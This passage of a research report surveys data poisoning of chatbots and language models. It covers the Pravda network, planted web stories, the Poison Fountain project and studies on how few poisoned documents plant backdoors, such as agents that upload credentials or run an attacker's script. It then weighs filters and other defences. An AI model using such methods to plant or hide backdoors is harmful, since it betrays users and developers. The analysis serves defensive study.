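The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten leading chatbots. It asked them about 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. About a third of the answers repeated the false claims. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* adds that NewsGuard and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab both found major chatbots citing Pravda content.

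A citation is good evidence that the chatbot's software retrieved a page while answering, but little evidence of whether the model had trained on that page. Accounts of the campaign often fail to distinguish retrieval from training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy writes that chatbots' training data incorporates the network's content, but the NewsGuard audit it cites measured the chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), described an attempt to infiltrate the "retrieved data" of chatbots.

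The later study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less repetition. The researchers entered 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. 5% of responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites.

The study attributes these references to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. If forty Pravda sites carry a false story about an obscure event that no newspaper has covered, a chatbot that searches for the event may find only the false version. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to publish accurate information on the subject or to have the chatbot say that it found no reliable source.

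The 5% figure doesn't refute NewsGuard's figure of one third, because the two tests used different questions and different chatbots. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had promoted, where the problem was likely to be worst. That is a reasonable way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users see them. The later study used only 13 prompts, so it can't establish the overall rate either.

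The answers may also have changed between the tests. NewsGuard had asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, banned the social network Truth Social. An appendix to the later study, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no references to Pravda sites for that question. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the same story and linked to fact-checkers. Publicity about a false story can lead fact-checkers to write about it, which fills the void.

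Data voids don't rule out manipulation. Lawfare explains that propagandists can exploit a void by repeating the same distinctive terms across many websites until search results reflect their version of events. The Pravda network's operators could be doing this on purpose, whether or not they also hope to get their text into training data.

A chatbot's answer doesn't show whether the model learned a claim in training or found it through a search. Researchers could switch off web search and ask the same questions, then compare models trained before and after the articles appeared. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda pages and one without, would provide stronger evidence. The audits support the conclusion that chatbots retrieved the network's material, but not that the material changed any model's weights.

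### Planted stories that spread through search

A smaller case shows how quickly retrieval can pick up planted text. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web page ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The writer invented everything on the page, including the championship the ranking was based on. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating it.

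Despite the title of Schneier's post, training is an unlikely explanation, because a day is too short to collect a new page, pre-train a large model on it and release the result. Web search is more likely, since it could have found the page within that time. The question was also an ideal data void, because nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists.

In June 2026, members of the Reddit group r/poisonai posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice president bit him. The search engine DuckDuckGo then showed users an AI summary saying that Trump was dead. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* reports that a fake news site had published a story based on the Reddit posts, so the claim seemed to have a second source. Trump is one of the most heavily covered people in the world, so the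 subject was not a data void. A system that gives weight to recent pages might still rank a new report of a death above older pages that don't mention one.

DuckDuckGo's answer appears to have been corrected by the time AdNews published *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). An operator can fix this kind of error by removing the bad pages from its search results. The Reddit posts may also have entered some company's training data, but the answer isn't evidence that they did.

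### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that appeared around the end of 2025, explicitly targets training data. Futurism reported in January 2026 that it tries to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting material that will damage their models, including code with deliberate errors. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If true, this would suggest that they understand crawlers, but it isn't evidence that the poisoning works.

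The project publishes its material through a public feed, and website owners can direct crawlers to it. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for the forum software Discourse, puts hidden links to poisoned pages on every page generated for visitors who aren't logged in. By default, it also marks the poisoned pages as off-limits in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may read on a website. The developer intended crawlers that follow these rules to miss the poison, so the add-on can affect only companies whose crawlers ignore robots.txt, or that get data from someone else's crawler that does.

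The poisoned code must then get through the developer's filters. The rules Graf and colleagues applied reject pages with too many symbols relative to words, which could exclude a page that is mostly code. Developers of coding models may also take their data from elsewhere. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that StarCoder2, an open coding model, relies on files from code repositories, so code on a web page would have to be uploaded to a public repository to reach it. Uploading the code gives an attacker another route, but it takes more work than adding a link to a forum.

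Retrieval at answer time is less likely here than with the Pravda sites. Search engines that obey robots.txt won't read the add-on's hidden pages, and users have little reason to ask a question that would lead to them. Poison Fountain would have to succeed through training, and it is unclear from Futurism's report how much of the feed has entered training sets or whether companies filter it out. Even if a company's next coding model made more mistakes, outsiders couldn't blame the feed without knowing what the model had trained on.

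## How many poisoned records are enough, and do they survive later training?

In models with up to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor with a rare trigger, regardless of the amount of clean data. More complicated behaviour has required far more poisoned documents, and to change how a model answers common questions, the poisoned text probably has to outweigh the clean text on the same subject. Later training on clean data often removes the poisoned behaviour, but some backdoors survive it, and an attacker who poisons two stages of training can revive a backdoor that seemed to be gone.

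### A share of the data or a fixed number

Earlier work on pre-training measured poison as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mostly assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the tokens, which is 100 million in a dataset of 100 billion and a billion in a dataset of a trillion. If an attack's success depends on this share, large models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more data and an attacker has to plant proportionally more.

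Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the dataset grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions, training three times at each level, for a total of 72 models.

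Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in every combination of model and dataset with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

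The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well even though the share fell more than twentyfold, which is strong evidence that, for this backdoor, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Applying the result to today's largest commercial models is still an extrapolation, since they are bigger and train on more data.

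Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without first turning the model into a chatbot. In a second experiment, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

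When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, however, the model needed more of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, replayed records that land in one batch would have less effect than the same records spread over many batches.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that ended in a three-word trigger, and changing the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted the results with

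success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same results. The coin-flip experiments pointed the same way, since 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 still had a strong effect in the two-choice test.

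The number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant only while the training method stays the same. Souly and colleagues also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But with the 1,000-example dataset, raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

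The length of the records may also matter. The poisoned pre-training documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The planted web comments described earlier averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens. The result for 250 documents therefore doesn't show that 250 comments would be enough.

### Why a rare trigger needs few examples

Suppose k poisoned records pair some context with the attacker's response, and m clean records pair the same context with a normal one. A model that fits this data perfectly gives the attacker's response with probability

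k / (k + m).

If the context is a trigger that no clean record contains, m is 0 and the probability is 1. Adding more clean records that lack the trigger does not change this.

For a common question, however, the number of correct answers, m, grows with the dataset. Suppose one clean document in 10,000 answers the question. A collection of 10 million documents then holds 1,000 correct answers, and 250 poisoned documents give the false answer a probability of 20%. A collection of a billion documents holds 100,000 correct answers, and the same 250 poisoned documents give the false answer a probability of 0.25%. To raise that probability to 50%, the attacker needs 1,000 poisoned documents in the smaller collection and 100,000 in the larger.

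This calculation explains why the size of the dataset matters so little for a rare trigger, but not why the attacker needs 250 documents instead of one. Models learn gradually, and clean updates between two poisoned examples can undo part of what the model learned from the first. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the longer stretches of clean data between poisoned ones. For example, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that in LoRA fine-tuning, a reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

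The claim about common questions has much less direct support. Zhang and colleagues tested one attack without a trigger, meant to change the model's opinions about products and facts, but only with 0.1% of the data poisoned. The experiments with Citroën and Renault used several doses, but did not isolate the effect of clean text about the two companies. It is therefore a plausible inference, not a tested result, that the number of poisoned documents must keep pace with the number of competing ones.

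### Behaviour that takes more examples

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a more complicated behaviour in an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Once the date in its instructions reached 2026, the agent was to carry out the user's request and also upload the user's credentials to an outside server. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

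No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the dataset. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near that boundary, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same data, differing only in their random starting conditions, ended with almost equal training losses but success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. But they varied the clean data only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so their evidence is weaker than that of Souly and colleagues, who covered a hundredfold range.

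Clean examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models uploaded credentials on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The clean examples had taught the model when not to act, which helps an attacker who needs the backdoor to go unnoticed.

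Complicated triggers also take more data to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers that required several strings to appear in the same prompt. With nine strings, some training runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. Adding strings makes a trigger harder to set off by accident, but with too many, the model can't learn it from a realistic number of records.

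### What survives a clean training stage

Developers normally follow pre-training with SFT and preference tuning, which an attacker who can only post on the web cannot access. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison from pre-training survives these later stages. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, then applied SFT and DPO on clean conversations about ordinary and harmful requests.

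Three of their four attacks left a measurable effect at a dose of 0.1%:

- A trigger that produces gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts. It still worked clearly when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001%, or a million tokens.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions extracted more text than a handwritten attack on clean models, in models with more than a billion parameters.
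- Conversations that favoured one product or false fact over its rival biased the model's later comparisons, without any trigger.
- A trigger that switches off refusals of harmful requests had no consistent effect.

The bias in product comparisons survived, but in the later Citroën and Renault experiments, SFT removed most of the shift in the larger models at the same dose. The two studies used different fine-tuning data and questions. Together, their results suggest that a planted opinion can survive, but that this depends heavily on the training that follows.

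The attack on refusals may have failed because safety training teaches the opposite behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models may have been too weak to learn the attack behaviour. The trigger did change the output, but often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer.

Souly and colleagues found more direct evidence that training on the opposite behaviour works against backdoors. They fine-tuned two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German after a trigger, using German questions with English answers. None of these examples were aimed at the trigger. Between 50 and 100 of them greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia.

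The German backdoor faded more slowly when Pythia continued pre-training on ordinary clean text. Meanwhile, the model got better at ignoring strings that merely resembled the trigger. This helps an attacker because a tester is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

### An agent backdoor that lasted

The strongest evidence that poisoning survives later training comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They wanted an agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server, so that the attacker could decide later what the script does. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. All later training was clean and consisted of SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several attempts at a task and rewards the better ones, here by checking shell commands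 automatically.

They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an honest user's request. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the malicious command in a single attempt, and how often they produced it at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

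| Model size (parameters) | File path, one attempt | File path, any of 32 | Punctuation, one attempt | Punctuation, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The largest model was the most vulnerable with both triggers. Clean models never produced the command, and the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

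The file path looks like a much better trigger than the punctuation, but some of the gap probably comes from the tasks used to test them. Many requests with a file path were for setup work, sometimes with a remote script, so a download fitted the task. The punctuation appeared in unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that involved downloading or installing.

Documents that stated the rule in plain prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, worked better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. The prose documents produced the results in the table. With sample conversations, the file-path attack on the largest model reached only 3.2% in 32 attempts, and the punctuation attack reached 0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a supposed fact from prose and can apply it in a new format, whereas sample conversations teach it a pattern of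 response that later training on conversations overwrites. They didn't test this explanation separately.

Their results at smaller doses limit what we can conclude about agents from the 250-document result. With 250 documents, the success rate after clean training was 0% for every combination of model and trigger they tried. With 2,500 documents, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, given 32 attempts. With 50,000, it worked on 0.8%, a drop the researchers attribute to chance because they ran each dose only once. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, so the success rate did not depend only on the number of poisoned documents.

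These results don't contradict the finding of Souly and colleagues, who planted gibberish and measured most of their models before any later training. Hu and colleagues also used much shorter documents. Their 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained less than an eighth of the poisoned text in the study by Souly and colleagues.

At the full dose of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 such documents. By the earlier estimate for web comments, getting that many past the filters would take almost 400 million attempts, even if each comment could hold a whole document. Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1% practical because an attacker could make the edits described earlier to Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the data for an earlier Olmo model. Wikipedia makes up far less of the newer Dolma 3, so the same edits would reach only about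 0.004% of that collection's documents.

The experiments suggest that later training removes a backdoor when it includes examples of the behaviour the backdoor changes. Safety training covers harmful requests, so it tends to restore refusals. The command-line agent's clean training probably didn't include examples of how to handle an invented file path. This is an inference from studies that used different models and doses, and no experiment described here varied only the overlap between the later training and the backdoored behaviour.

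### Small amounts of poison at two stages

A backdoor that clean training has suppressed may still be easy to bring back. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned SFT and preference data separately and together, using Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger sentence "I need an honest answer, no games".

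The SFT data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time immediately after SFT. Clean preference training then brought the success rate close to zero in all four models, whether it used DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning method often used with a reward model.

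The researchers poisoned the DPO data by adding the trigger to prompts and swapping the preferred and rejected responses. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Success rate after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
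| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals amounts to about 22 examples. Alone, these would have had no visible effect after clean DPO, but when 1% of the preference pairs were also poisoned, the attack succeeded every time. Clean DPO probably makes the harmful response unlikely without erasing the link between the trigger and compliance, so a little poison in the preference data is enough to bring the response back.

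Sanderson and colleagues call the apparent weakness of each attack alone the "single-attacker illusion". The name fits the SFT attack better than the DPO attack, which succeeded 92.8% of the time on its own. Their claim that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% works best also needs caution, because the budget adds a share of the refusal examples to a share of a separate preference dataset. The attacker's effort depends on the number of poisoned records, and one percentage point may represent a very different number in each.

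The PPO results are a clearer case of two attacks that depend on each other. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs used for the reward model and PPO had almost no effect alone, and the same was true of poisoning 2% of the refusals. Together they produced a working backdoor in the three larger models, probably because the SFT poison makes the chatbot produce more of the harmful answers that the reward model favours. Such answers were too rare in the dishonest annotator's attack described earlier. The backdoor failed in the smallest model even when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned.

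Inserting clean DPO between the poisoned SFT and the poisoned PPO largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and the reward model could no longer revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived better into PPO.

The combined attacks also relied on using the same trigger at both stages. In a test with two attackers who used different triggers, the DPO trigger changed Llama's answers strongly, while the SFT trigger changed them only slightly. With PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect. One attacker who can reach both datasets is therefore a much greater concern than unrelated attackers. Such an attacker could, for example, post conversations that a company uses for SFT and vote on others that it uses as preference data.

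### How far repeated retraining can drift

A retraining loop gives an attacker many chances to make a small change. A simple detector shows when these changes add up and when they stop. It keeps a centre c, its estimate of the normal reading, and accepts any reading within a distance r of that centre. At each retraining, it moves the centre towards the average of the newly accepted readings:

c′ = (1 − η)c + η · (average of new readings),

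where η is the weight given to new data. Let the true average be 0, so that c is also the detector's error. The attacker supplies a share α of the accepted readings and places each one at the edge of what the detector accepts, c + r. The honest readings average 0. Substituting these values gives

c′ = c + η[αr − (1 − α)c].

The attacker's readings push the centre up by an amount proportional to αr, and the honest ones pull it back by an amount proportional to (1 − α)c. The pull grows with the error, so the drift stops where the two are equal:

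c* = αr / (1 − α).

With 10% of the readings, the attacker can move the centre by at most a ninth of r, however many times the operator retrains. If α is greater than one half, c* is greater than r, so honest readings near 0 fall outside the accepted range before the centre reaches c*, and the detector discards them. The attacker then supplies all the new data, and the centre moves by ηr every round without limit.

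The table gives the error when r is 1 and η is 0.2, with honest readings all equal to 0.

| Attacker's share of accepted readings | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 8.2 | None |
| 100% | 2.0 | 10 | None |

Capping each source's contribution therefore limits the total drift as well as its speed. In practice honest readings vary, so the detector would start to discard some of them earlier than in this example, and a safe cap would have to be well below one half.

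A cap can't help if one compromised sensor supplies all the readings, as in the attacks on industrial detectors described earlier. The operator can instead keep some trusted older data in every training set, which pulls the centre back just as honest readings do. However, the older data also slows the detector's adaptation to real changes and can keep it from adapting fully. If half of each training set is old data and the plant's true average moves from 0 to 1, the centre settles at 0.5 and never reaches the new average.

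More frequent retraining speeds up the drift without changing its limit, provided the attacker's share stays the same. Ten rounds take about two days on a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, and ten months if the operator retrains monthly. More frequent retraining also speeds up recovery. Once the attack stops, each clean round in this example removes a fifth of the remaining error, leaving about 11% after ten rounds. A backdoor in a language model may fade more slowly, because clean text without the trigger doesn't directly correct it.

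Some models update after every record instead of retraining in rounds. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied classifiers that update this way and separate two classes with a straight boundary. The attacker could alter a limited number of records, but the software forced every record into a fixed range, which ruled out extreme values. Attacks designed around the order of the records did much more damage than attacks that ignored it. One attack concentrated changes at the start of the stream to teach the model a false rule, then altered records at regular intervals to reinforce it.

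Classifiers whose learning rate fell quickly were more vulnerable. This may be because later updates were too small to displace the effect of early poison. For example, if a running estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the first reading, a ninth towards the second, a sixteenth towards the third, and so on, the first reading always keeps at least a sixth of the total weight. If the estimate instead moves a tenth of the way each time, the first reading's weight falls to about 0.05% after 50 more readings. A steady learning rate lets clean data undo the effect of old poison, but it also lets new poison continue to affect the model.

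Wang and Chaudhuri found that attacks were more effective when the attacker only needed to corrupt the final classifier than when the attacker wanted to cause errors throughout the stream. A deployed model that keeps learning is closer to the second case. Their attacker also knew every record in advance. An attacker on a live service doesn't know what other users will send next, so these results are closer to a worst case than to what a real attack would likely achieve.

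### Conditions that help or hinder an attack

The table brings together the evidence on the conditions that affect poisoning of a model's weights.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An attacker who can write responses, or poison two training stages, needs fewer records | Strong for writing responses; moderate for two stages, from one study of models with up to 8 billion parameters |
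| Number of records | More records help, and the number usually matters more than the share when the trigger is rare | Strong for simple backdoors in models with up to 13 billion parameters; weak for agents |
| Rarity of the trigger | A trigger absent from clean data should need fewer records; one made of many parts needs more | Moderate; the comparison with common behaviour is mainly an inference |
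| Competing data | Clean examples on the same subject should weaken the attack, but examples without the trigger can help to hide it | Moderate for hiding a backdoor; weak for the number needed to change common answers |
| Filtering | Each rejected record forces the attacker to submit more | Moderate; measured for one open collection of web text |
| Later training | Clean examples of the affected behaviour usually weaken a backdoor, but large doses can survive | Strong that both outcomes occur; weak on predicting which |
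| Retraining frequency | Frequent retraining speeds up both drift and repair; a cap on the attacker's share limits the drift | Weak; derived from a simple model, with no direct test of frequency |

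## How can poisoned records be detected before and after training?

Operators can detect crude poisoned records from their content, but in one recent test no content filter caught more than 6% of carefully made ones. Testing the trained model can reveal poisoning that the filters missed, mostly when the testers know roughly what to look for. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they act before, during or after training, and an operator can use all three kinds. Poison that is hard to see in the data may still be easy to notice in the model, so *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* treats stealth in the data and stealth in the model separately.

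Most of these checks look for injected records. Replayed records are genuine, so duplicate removal and freshness checks are better ways to detect them. For sensor readings, physical watermarking is also better suited to detecting replays.

### What a good filter does to a million records

Suppose a training set of a million records contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

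| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records (250) | about 238 | about 12 |
| Clean records (999,750) | about 9,998 | about 989,752 |

The filter flags about 10,200 records, of which 2.3% are poisoned. An operator who banned every account behind a flagged record would mostly ban honest users. Reading the flagged records at one a minute would take about 170 hours.

Discarding all the flagged records may still be worthwhile. It removes 1% of the clean data and leaves 12 poisoned records, far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to plant a backdoor in the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker could get 250 poisoned records past the filter by submitting 5,000. But 32% of the flagged records would then be poisoned, so a reviewer who read a small sample would probably notice the attack.

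Running a second filter with the same error rates on the flagged records could shorten the list for reviewers. If the two filters made unrelated mistakes, about 226 poisoned records and 100 clean ones would remain. But two filters that both react to odd wording would flag many of the same clean records.

When poison is rarer, a larger share of the records a filter flags are clean. Poison made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. If 250 poisoned records made up that share of a dataset, the same filter would flag about 1.6 million records, and only one in 6,600 of those would be poisoned.

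A filter with a 95% detection rate may also miss one kind of attack entirely, and a real attacker may use only that kind. For example, if a test includes equal numbers of records from 20 kinds of attack, a filter that catches every record from 19 kinds and none from the twentieth averages 95%.

### Outliers, clusters and content filters

An outlier test turns each record into an embedding and flags those that lie far from the rest. A cluster test looks for groups of records that are unusually close together, such as a batch written from one template. Either can work when poisoned records contain strange text or resemble one another. Both fail when poisoned records look like ordinary ones, or make up so much of the data that nothing stands out. They can also flag clean records that are unusual or share a format.

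Draganov and colleagues tested such checks on their attack, which adapts subliminal learning to plant a preference through ordinary-looking answers. One filter flagged records whose words were much more common in the suspect data than in a reference dataset. Another used a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to look for suspicious themes and remove matching records. They also gave each filter an unrealistic advantage. The word filter received a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and the language model received a full description of the attack, including its subject.

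| Filter | Standard backdoor caught | Hidden preference caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language model | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Word frequency, with a clean version | Not reported | 4.3–5.4% | Not reported |
| Language model, told about the attack | Not reported | 1.4–5.8% | Not reported |

The filters worked perfectly on a standard backdoor with an odd inserted word, but they barely detected the hidden preference. When the language model was not given the description of the attack, it flagged clean data more often than poisoned data. One likely reason is that the attacker had already removed answers that another language-model check flagged as suspicious.

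Five more tests failed to stop the attack reliably. Four looked for outliers or clusters among embeddings. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained on the records they didn't flag, it still named the planted subject as its favourite in 30–82% of answers. The fifth was a classifier trained on actual poisoned records for the same four subjects, which no real defender would have. It cut the rate for Stalin to zero, but the rates for the other three stayed between 34% and 56%.

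These results are strong evidence that a filter can fail even when its operator knows how an attack works. They are weaker evidence about small amounts of poison, because every answer in the datasets came from the biased teacher, which left the outlier and cluster tests with no clean majority for comparison. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern that the filters missed.

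Content filters that examine records one at a time also can't detect poisoning by deletion, in which an attacker removes genuine records, because the deleted records are no longer there to examine. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* points out that researchers have paid little attention to this kind of poisoning.

### Agreement, caps and coordinated accounts

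An operator who knows which account sent each record can limit poison without recognising it. One way is to require agreement among independent users. Suppose the operator picks three accounts at random from the many that voted on an answer, and trains on the answer only if all three approved. If attackers hold 10% of the accounts and every honest user rejects a false answer, it passes with probability

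0.1³ = 0.1%.

But a good answer that 80% of users like passes only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. Requiring only two of the three approvals raises this to 90%, but the false answer then passes 2.8% of the time.

Agreement among accounts is a useful signal only if they belong to different people and enough honest users vote. On an obscure subject, the attacker may cast most of the votes. The operator can refuse to learn from answers with few votes, but this also discards honest feedback on obscure subjects.

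A cap limits how much one account can contribute. With a cap of five records, an attacker who wants to place 250 needs at least 50 accounts, while an honest enthusiast who submits 400 useful corrections loses 395 of them. A softer version keeps all the records and limits their combined effect on the weights. If g is the total gradient from one account's records in a training step, the operator replaces it with

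g · min(1, C / ‖g‖),

where C is the largest effect that one account may have. Unlike the clipping that Noor and colleagues tested, this makes 50 copies from one account share a single limit in that step. The operator has to apply the limit across steps as well, or the copies could regain their influence by arriving in different batches.

Because one person may control many accounts, operators also look for coordination. Suppose two accounts each vote on 20 answers, chosen independently from 10,000. On average they have

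20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04

answers in common. If they share ten, they are probably not acting independently. But if both choose from the 50 most popular answers, they share eight on average without any coordination. The test therefore has to take popularity into account.

Timing, similar wording and a shared network address are further signs of coordination. These signs are weaker when an attacker's accounts behave like unrelated people. Honest groups can also look coordinated, such as a class working on the same assignment or colleagues in one office. Giving the whole group the weight of one user loses less honest data than deleting its records, but it still removes most of the group's influence.

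### Robust losses and influence estimates

During training, an operator can reduce the effect of records that the model fits badly. An early example is TRIM, a method for linear regression (predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs) proposed by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. It fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, fits the model again to those, and repeats until the selection settles. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ and the set I of n records that minimise

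Σ ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the records i in I,

where ℓᵢ is the squared error on record i. The operator needs an estimate of n, the number of clean records.

The simplest model predicts the same value every time, so its best fit is an average. The table shows the result of keeping four readings out of five when fitting such a model.

| Honest readings | False reading | Average of all five | Reading dropped | Average after trimming |
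|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 10, 11 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| 9, 10, 10, 11 | 11 | 10.2 | 9 | 10.5 |

In the first row, trimming removes the false reading and restores the correct average of 10. In the second, the false reading looks normal, so trimming discards a genuine one and increases the error.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on data about health care, loans and house prices. Models trained with it had an average squared error within 1% of that of models trained without poison. Without a defense, their strongest attack in a case study on the blood thinner warfarin changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93%. But they tested only attacks that made predictions worse overall. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for a single patient may not need any records with large errors.

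Detecting backdoors in neural networks requires a different signal, because a model may learn an obvious trigger quickly and then fit the poisoned records well. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* proposes BaDLoss, which examines how the loss on each record changes during training. In tests with several attacks at once, it reduced the average attack success rate on the CIFAR-10 images to 8%, compared with 63% for other defences. On ImageNet-1k, a much larger collection, the rate fell from 89% to 16%. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. The tests all used image classifiers, so they don't establish that the method works on language models.

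Influence estimates start from the model's behaviour and work back to the records responsible for it. They ask how much the loss on a test example t would change if training gave slightly more weight to record z. The classical estimate is

influence(z, t) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ(z) and ∇ℓ(t) are the gradients of the loss on the record and on the test example, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The result is large when the two gradients are closely aligned, once H has adjusted for how easily each weight can move. H is too large to calculate exactly for a big model, so researchers approximate it.

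This method requires the operator to first train a model on the suspect data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied it to models that summarise text. The 10% of records with the most influence contained 71–73% of the poisoned ones, and the top 20% contained 87–89%. Extending the search to the top half tripled the number of clean records flagged. Even the 20% setting flags far too many clean records to serve as a final filter, so the method passes those records to a second check that examines their meaning.

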